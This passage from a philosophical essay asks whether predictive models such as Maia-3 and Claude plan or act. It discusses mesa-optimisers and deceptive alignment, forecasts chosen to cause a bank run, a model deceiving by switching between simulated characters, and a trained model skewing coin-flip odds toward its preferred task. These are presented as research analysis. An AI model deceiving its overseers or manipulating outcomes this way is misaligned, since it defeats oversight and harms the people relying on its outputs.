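*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards, without being trained to predict another player. The researchers could decode a plan covering each square of the board from the network's internal states, and the network seemed to form these plans by a kind of search. The plans lead to the network's own moves, which training rewarded for solving the puzzle, so the planner's goal governs the system's behaviour. Leela's network might contain similar machinery, but it learned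 to match the choices of a search program. Its look-ahead could therefore serve the goal of winning, the goal of predicting that program, or both, and in most positions these lead to the same output.

### Two readings of a planned rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending with that word, and the representation affected the earlier words in the line. "Rabbit" was therefore planned, but there are two ways to understand the plan.

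On the forecast reading, the representation is a prediction that a poet who had written the first line would probably end the second with "rabbit", and the model gives high probability to the words such a poet would use to lead up to it. On the target reading, "rabbit" is an outcome the model pursues, and the model chooses the earlier words because they help it reach that outcome.

The experiments on Haiku fit both the view that the model predicts how a line will end and the view that it aims for an ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which could be its next most likely ending or its second choice of target. When they added "green", they may have changed what the model expected or what it aimed for. In the coding experiment, researchers moved a model's representation of a subtask from one program to another. The model may have pursued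 the new subtask, or it may have predicted what a programmer with that subtask would write.

Interrupting the plan would be a better test. Suppose a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 70% and "habit" 30%, and a researcher then forces the line to begin "His hunger was a powerful". Suppose also that this opening has a probability of 2% in lines that end with "rabbit" and 20% in lines that end with "habit". By Bayes' rule, the forecast for "rabbit" should fall to

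(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.19

A model that pursued "rabbit" would keep looking for a way back to it, perhaps by adding words until "rabbit" fitted. Bratman and colleagues expect an adopted plan to resist reconsideration in this way. But some poets also persist with a word they have planned, and an accurate forecast would reflect that. The researcher would therefore need to give people the same opening and count how often they still end the line with "rabbit". If the model did so much more often than people, that would favour the target reading.

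Another test would vary the poet's skill. A researcher could show a base model several poems by a child who often misses the rhyme, followed by the first line of another. On the forecast reading, the model should give a rhyme a lower probability than it would for a skilled poet, just as a good chess predictor gives the smothered mate a lower probability when the player is a beginner. If the model represented the child's tendency to miss rhymes but still steered every line towards a rhyme, rhyming would look more like the model's own target. The open base models that Maar and colleagues tested rhymed less reliably than their instruction-tuned versions. The base models may have been predicting imperfect poets, or they may just have been worse at rhyming.

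The forecast reading is more plausible for base models, because they are trained only to match text that people wrote. The target reading is a serious possibility for Haiku, because later training can reward a model for writing good poems, whether or not a person would have written them. Even if the target reading is right, a target that lasts for one line is far from a lasting goal. It is also unclear whether the target is the word or the animal, since the "rabbit" feature seems to represent both. Rajcic and Søgaard raised the same difficulty about the mouse and the cheese.

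### How a predictor could acquire an aim of its own

Taylor worried in 2016 that a predictor might produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. That would be an error about someone else's goal, so it wouldn't make the predictor an agent. But she also described an extreme case in which the system contains an optimiser that has its own goal and selects which predictions to output. The predictions would be correct only when accuracy served that goal.

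*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training might produce an optimiser, which it defines as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a trained network that meets this definition a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective that training used to select the network.

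Their example is a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same reward throughout training. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, where the second network would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

They give several reasons why training might favour internal search. Besides taking up less space than a long list of answers, search adapts to each new case, which they illustrate with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours. It can tune the network's responses to N different kinds of situation, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in every situation. The best choice is

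x* = arg max [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build, so f(x) = 20x and x can be at most 50. With 10 kinds of situation, direct tuning supplies 100 bits in each, while putting everything into search supplies only 50. With 100 kinds, tuning supplies 10 bits in each and search still supplies 50. Hubinger and colleagues say the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it shows why they expect search to become more useful as tasks become more varied, and predicting text by millions of writers is an extremely varied task.

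They also discuss predicting people directly. Because people often pursue goals, a system that reasons about them will probably have to reason about optimisation, and it could then use the same machinery to optimise for itself. The robot version of the café predictor shows that an engineer can make this happen with a small change. But having this machinery doesn't explain why training would connect it to a new goal.

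The main reply is that training on fixed text rewards only accuracy. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) illustrates this with a fictional hero. Heroes in stories usually have enemies, so a good predictor adds enemies to the story, which makes its predictions more accurate but harms the hero. Training does not reward the predictor for helping the hero or for pursuing any goal of its own. If a model gives a word too high a probability because the word suits such a goal, its average log loss rises, and training will push the probability back down.

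This is a good argument against large, frequent distortions, but much weaker against small or rare ones. Giving a word 62% when its true probability is 60% raises the average loss by less than 0.001. A distortion from 60% to 90% that affects one prediction in a million adds about 0.0000003 to the average, and one that appears only in situations missing from the training text adds nothing. Two networks that give the same probabilities on all the training text have the same loss, just as the network that sought doors and the one that sought red things earned the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a network with another objective performs well in training because doing so serves that objective.

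The answer shows that a hidden aim could survive training, but not that training is likely to produce one. An extra aim gives a network no advantage in log loss, and the machinery for pursuing it takes up parameters that could improve the network's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to discourage internal optimisers, and a language model has only a fixed number of layers for each token. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are less limited in this way. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments instead of examples, and in 2019 they were certain that no existing system had produced a dangerous mesa-optimiser.

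More recent evidence partly supports both sides. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models, which suggests that no aim other than prediction was strongly distorting the models' direct answers. But calibration is averaged over many questions, so it would barely change if only a few answers were distorted.

The puzzles where Leela's network rejected a winning sacrifice show that a predictor's errors can be systematic. As with the red doors, training had produced a tendency that probably helped in ordinary cases and went wrong in unusual ones. Here, the network preferred safe moves. But this preference is a bias in how the network rates moves, and the researchers didn't find a second search with its own goal.

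Researchers are also developing ways to compare a model's actions with what it seems to believe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that has to reach a goal on a grid, and evaluates its moves against beliefs about the grid decoded from its internal states. This comparison helps to distinguish a model that is mistaken about the grid from one that has a different goal, because a move that makes no sense on the real grid may be sensible given the model's beliefs. The study also uses a decoder trained to read the model's next ten moves from its internal states, both just before it starts reasoning and just before it acts.

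None of the experiments covered so far found a base model that gave up accuracy to pursue the same aim across unrelated texts. To look for such an aim, researchers could collect a base model's errors on many kinds of document and check whether they favour a common outcome. They would then need to find an internal representation of that outcome and remove it. If removing it made the model's predictions more accurate in all those documents, the representation had been serving something other than prediction.

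## Whether a predictor acts when its outputs are carried out

A predictor with no aim of its own can still move things in the world if someone connects its outputs to machinery. For example, an engineer could connect Maia-3, which predicts human chess moves, to a real board in three stages.

At first, Maia-3 only prints the probability of each move. Suppose White can force the smothered mate, and Maia-3 gives the queen sacrifice 60%, a rook move 30% and all other moves combined 10%. Spectators can use or ignore these probabilities, but only the two human players act on the board.

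The engineer then replaces the human playing White with a program that draws a move at random according to the network's odds and a robot arm that plays it. The network does the same arithmetic as before, but the 60% now determines how often the arm sacrifices the queen in such positions, as well as describing how often people do. If the program draws the queen sacrifice, the network made that move likely and a random number selected it.

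Finally, the engineer adds a camera. After Black's rook takes the queen, Maia-3 receives the new position, the program draws the knight move, and the arm delivers checkmate. Each move now affects which positions Maia-3 will receive later. AI researchers commonly call any software an agent if it observes an environment and acts on it in a closed loop like this, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) note in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A digital thermostat meets that standard, so meeting it doesn't settle whether anything chose to sacrifice the queen. The network hasn't changed since it was only printing odds, so if something has begun to act, it is because of the new connections.

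### Simulators and role play

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus uses "simulator" for a predictor that a program repeatedly samples from, and "simulacra" for the characters and events in the results. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics and the simulacra to the things those laws govern. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, and nobody concludes from either result that the laws have or haven't learned the material.

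If the engineer sets Maia-3 to a low rating, the arm will play like a beginner, and at a high rating it will play much better. With a second arm, Maia-3 could play both sides, with one simulated player attacking Black's king and another defending it. In janus's view, the aim of winning with White belongs to the simulated player, not the network. A predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

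The physics comparison has weaknesses, some of which janus acknowledges. Physical laws apply to the complete state of the world, while a chess position or a page of text leaves out much of what determined the next move or word. The distinction also assumes that training produced a network that only predicts, but a network with a hidden aim could simulate the same beginners and experts. A sceptic might add that "simulator" means little more than "predictor whose outputs someone samples", and distracts from what the training data contain.

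Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's behavior as role play. A developer places a description of a helpful assistant before the user's words, so the most plausible continuation is what that assistant would say. We can say that the chatbot is playing someone who believes Paris is the capital of France, without attributing the belief to the network. They compare the chatbot to an improviser because its part isn't fixed in advance.

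In their example, a chatbot playing 20 questions says it has thought of an object, answers 15 questions and then names a piano. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name an organ, which fits the earlier answers just as well. A person who had settled on a piano at the start wouldn't do that. Similarly, if we rerun Maia-3 from the position just after White's knight reached h6, one run may continue with the queen sacrifice and another with a retreat, so there may be no single plan behind the knight move. Models can settle some things early, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line that ended with that word.

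One objection is that role play implies a player behind the role. janus rejects this because an agent that cared about playing roles well would have reasons to make its material easier to predict and to avoid being shut down, and ordinary predictive training rewards neither. Shanahan and colleagues agree that the simulator has "no agency of its own", but they acknowledge that role-played actions can have real effects. If a chatbot with email access plays a swindler and persuades someone to send money, the victim still loses the money. Their account is mainly about base models, and they say further training may make the distinction between the simulator and its characters less clear.

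### Four candidates for having moved the queen

The queen's move could be an action of the simulated player, the network, or the whole system of network, sampler, camera and arm, or it could be nobody's action. People already deal with cases where the source of words or movements may not be the one who acts.

| Case | Who acts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An actor playing Hamlet stabs a colleague with a real sword | The actor | The actor controls the sword, whatever Hamlet intends |
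| A politician makes a promise that a ghostwriter wrote | The politician | She adopts the words as her own |
| A puppet bows | The puppeteer | He chooses the movement |
| A chess player reads a forecast that she will sacrifice her queen, and does so | The player | She could have ignored the forecast |

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes closest to saying that nobody acts. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, and that this requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's outputs. Random sampling doesn't change this, because it makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make anything the author of that output.

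Keshet is right about sampling, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. If the engineer sets the temperature to zero, no randomness is left, and the case against agency rests on whether the network's states mean anything to the network, which philosophers dispute. Responsibility also requires more than action. A dog that steals a sausage has acted, although it can't be held responsible for the theft. In each case in the table, a person with reasons controls what happens, but no such person picks the queen move for the arm. Responsibility therefore plausibly lies with the people who built and deployed the system, as Keshet concludes. But saying "nobody acts" leaves out that the moves depend on the position and lead to checkmate.

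*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats agency as a status that people grant, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. A chess club could record the queen move as Maia-3's or as the engineer's. That choice would determine who lost rating points after a defeat, but it wouldn't change how the system responds to the board.

Keeling and Street (2026) make the best case for the simulated agent in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They use Dennett's predictive test for beliefs and desires, and consider two friends playing a ruthless queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. Each friend predicts the other's character by asking what that character wants. But the friends' minds explain everything the characters do, as well as what happens when someone steps out of character, so there is no need to suppose that the characters have minds too.

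Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no unified mind behind it to explain what it does. It also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway treats as a friend in the film *Cast Away*. Two users of a chatbot can check their guesses about the character against its replies, whereas two people guessing what Wilson thinks would have no way to settle a disagreement. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a lasting companion is an illusion, since a different data centre may produce each reply. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, not in any one machine.

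Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the entity to the conversation and calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If the same network played on a thousand boards, there would be a thousand simulated players. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this approach deals mostly with mechanics and neglects what the interaction is like. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* contrasts a chatbot's character with fictional characters. Frodo can move a reader only through the story Tolkien wrote, whereas a chatbot's character responds to what the user has just said.

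Assuming that White wants checkmate helps an opponent predict Maia-3's moves. Hamlet's desires also help predict what the actor playing him will do next, although only the actor performs the stabbing. Keeling and Street can reply that the actor's mind explains the stabbing and that Maia-3 has no equivalent. Their case then depends on Dennett's standard, which they adopt without defending. The standard also gives odd results when Maia-3 samples a move that it gave a probability of 1%. A person who makes that move has usually misjudged the position, but the simulated player blunders because of a random number.

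The network itself is a stronger candidate for being an agent if it has aims that its characters don't share. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of views about chatbots. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the helpful assistant as a mask and could use it to pursue its own aims. At the other, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have agency.

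Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, but they report some evidence against an extreme shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and continued the file. A hidden agent with consistent goals would probably have shown itself more often in such cases. There is even less reason to think the network is the one acting in Maia-3's case, because it gives odds that match what people play and doesn't choose moves for their effect, as a puppeteer would. A separate program then plays a move from those odds without anyone approving it first.

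That leaves the whole system as a candidate for the agent. In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio defends a broad version of this answer, in which agency belongs to networks of relations instead of individuals with special properties. A narrower version fits the chess case well. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to". The queen move wasn't up to any single component, because the network set the odds, the engineer chose the temperature and a random number determined the move.

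Marks and colleagues describe how a system could deceive people although none of the characters it simulates lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know and Alice is never asked, so only the switching explains the deception.

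It is hard to decide where the system ends. The engineer and the power station also contribute to the queen move, and if they all count as parts of the system, the answer is barely informative. A reasonable boundary includes only the parts that make the moves respond to the board. Even then, being part of a system that acts is different from acting, just as a ghostwriter can help produce a politician's promise without promising anything.

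When Maia-3 is connected to the arm and camera, the whole system makes the move, in the undemanding sense of acting that AI researchers use. Considering the player that Maia-3 simulates is useful for predicting which move the system will make. Neither point shows that the network chooses the probabilities it outputs for the effects they will have.

### How simulated agents differ from the agents predicted

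A perfect predictor of experts doesn't necessarily generate expert behaviour. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for this that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not remove.

The predictor may treat its own sampled actions as evidence about what the agent knew. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an expert trader has private information that is right 90% of the time. A model trains on records of the trades and results, but never sees the information. It gives buying and selling 50% each. Once the record shows that the expert has bought, Bayes' rule gives

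P(rise | expert bought) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now a program samples "buy" from the model's predicted odds and buys the share. The choice was random, so the chance of a rise is still 50%. But the record looks the same as if the expert had bought, so the model still predicts a rise with 90% confidence. Its average log loss on whether the share rises is 1.20, compared with 0.33 when the expert trades.

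Douglas and colleagues use the term "auto-suggestive delusion" for a model treating its own outputs as evidence, a problem that earlier researchers had identified. A language model might guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, then treat that guess as evidence and repeat the name with growing confidence. A chess model can make a similar mistake about what a player has calculated. People who sacrifice a queen have usually worked out what follows, so if the model randomly samples an unsound queen sacrifice, it may then predict the moves of someone who had a good reason for it.

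The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The code's first ten settings never changed, and the last five varied from game to game. The model was trained on experts who always knew the code, so it learned that flipping one of the last five switches meant the new setting was right. It then applied the same rule to its own guesses. After further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, the error (KL divergence) in its confidence that the lock had opened fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training had mainly corrected what the model predicted about its own actions.

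The other problem is that a simulated agent may avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond and then picking a heart always loses.

Suppose 800 people play at random. Of the 400 who start with a heart, 200 win. Of the 400 who start with a diamond, only the 100 who pick two more diamonds win. A model that learns from these games and has to predict a winner's first card will correctly give a diamond a probability of one third, because 100 of the 300 winners started with one.

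If a program plays the model's predictions, this is a poor strategy. Every winner who started with a diamond also finished with diamonds, so the program would do the same and always win from there. Yet it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, and its overall chance of winning is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The model gives the diamond a low probability because most of the people in its data would have spoiled the plan later, even though the program wouldn't. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The same thing could happen in chess if an engineer asked a model for the moves of players who went on to win. The model might avoid a sacrifice that needs four accurate follow-up moves because most players in its records missed one of them, even if the model would have found all four.

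Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on a best strategy if the original players chose each option at least some of the time. They also tested a small network trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. When they prompted it to win against a random opponent, it averaged 0.71 points per game when moving first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. They haven't shown how large either problem is in full-sized language models.

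Someone who intends to carry out a plan can rely on their own later choices, but the model in the card game predicts as though an average player will take over after the first card. A simulated player can make sensible individual moves without basing them on what it will do later. Training the model on its own games can correct this.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

Once the arm plays Maia-3's moves, the model's predictions help to cause what they predict. This can happen without any machinery if people read a forecast and respond to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

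f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

A forecast of 30% reassures people and lowers the true probability to about 25%. A forecast of 70% alarms them and raises it to about 72%. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the probabilities they produce. Oesterheld and colleagues call such self-fulfilling forecasts fixed points. A predictor could honestly give any of the three, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

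A forecast can have effects without being selected for them. If the AI publishes 30% because 30% of similar banks failed in the past, the forecast makes a run less likely, but that effect played no part in producing the number. The forecast would be selected for its effects only if the AI or its training compared the effects of different forecasts and favoured the one with the best result.

Even accuracy can be a dangerous goal when a forecast affects the outcome. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected log loss of 0.33. By the formula above, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 97%. It raises the true probability of a run to 94% and has an expected loss of 0.25. An AI that chose forecasts to minimize expected loss would exaggerate the danger and almost guarantee a bank run, because near-certain events are easier to predict.

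Chan (2022) also found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible in general for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which chess move or word comes next.

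Maia-3's predictions of the arm's moves are an extreme case. The program picks each move with exactly the probability Maia-3 assigns it, so any probabilities Maia-3 assigns are correct. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected log loss is 0.90. If Maia-3 assigned 100% to a pointless pawn move, the arm would always play it and the loss would be zero. A system selected for accuracy about its own moves could therefore become perfectly predictable while playing terrible chess. Training on human games doesn't encourage this, because those moves are already fixed.

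### What training on outcomes changes

One way the newspaper could keep training its AI is to collect data on what happened after each forecast and train the AI to match those outcomes, treating the data as fixed. An AI that began by forecasting 30% would move to about 25%, then 20%, and eventually settle near 10%. One that began at 70% would move up towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind end at or near a fixed point. The AI's influence on outcomes affects which forecast it settles on, but the training never rewards it for that influence.

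Alternatively, the newspaper could try different forecasts, score each one after readers had responded, and reinforce those that scored best. This would push the AI towards forecasting 97%, because the training would then reward a forecast for making events more predictable.

The engineer can do something similar by rewarding Maia-3 for each game the arm wins. As with reinforcement learning in language models, the probabilities Maia-3 gives to moves then stop matching how people play, and training has selected them for their effects on the board. This makes it more plausible that the network moved the queen. But the network itself selects moves for their effects only if it works out where they lead, and it may only have learned which moves tend to win.

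Marks and colleagues found a sign that further training can shift a language model's predictions towards outcomes it prefers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message with the result of a coin flip. The flip would decide between a task the model had preferred in earlier tests and one it had strongly disfavored, such as planning to poison a city's water. In one version, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, while the base model usually assigned about 50% to each side.

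A fair coin should get even odds, so the base model was predicting. The further-trained model was doing something else, since it favored the side that led to the preferred task. If a program samples the result from these odds, the sampled word determines which task comes next in the text, so uneven odds could make the preferred task more likely. The experiment doesn't show that the network favored that side in order to get the task. Marks and colleagues suggest that traits of the assistant character may leak into text the model writes for other people. If so, the preference belongs to the simulated assistant, even though it appears in a prediction about someone else's coin.
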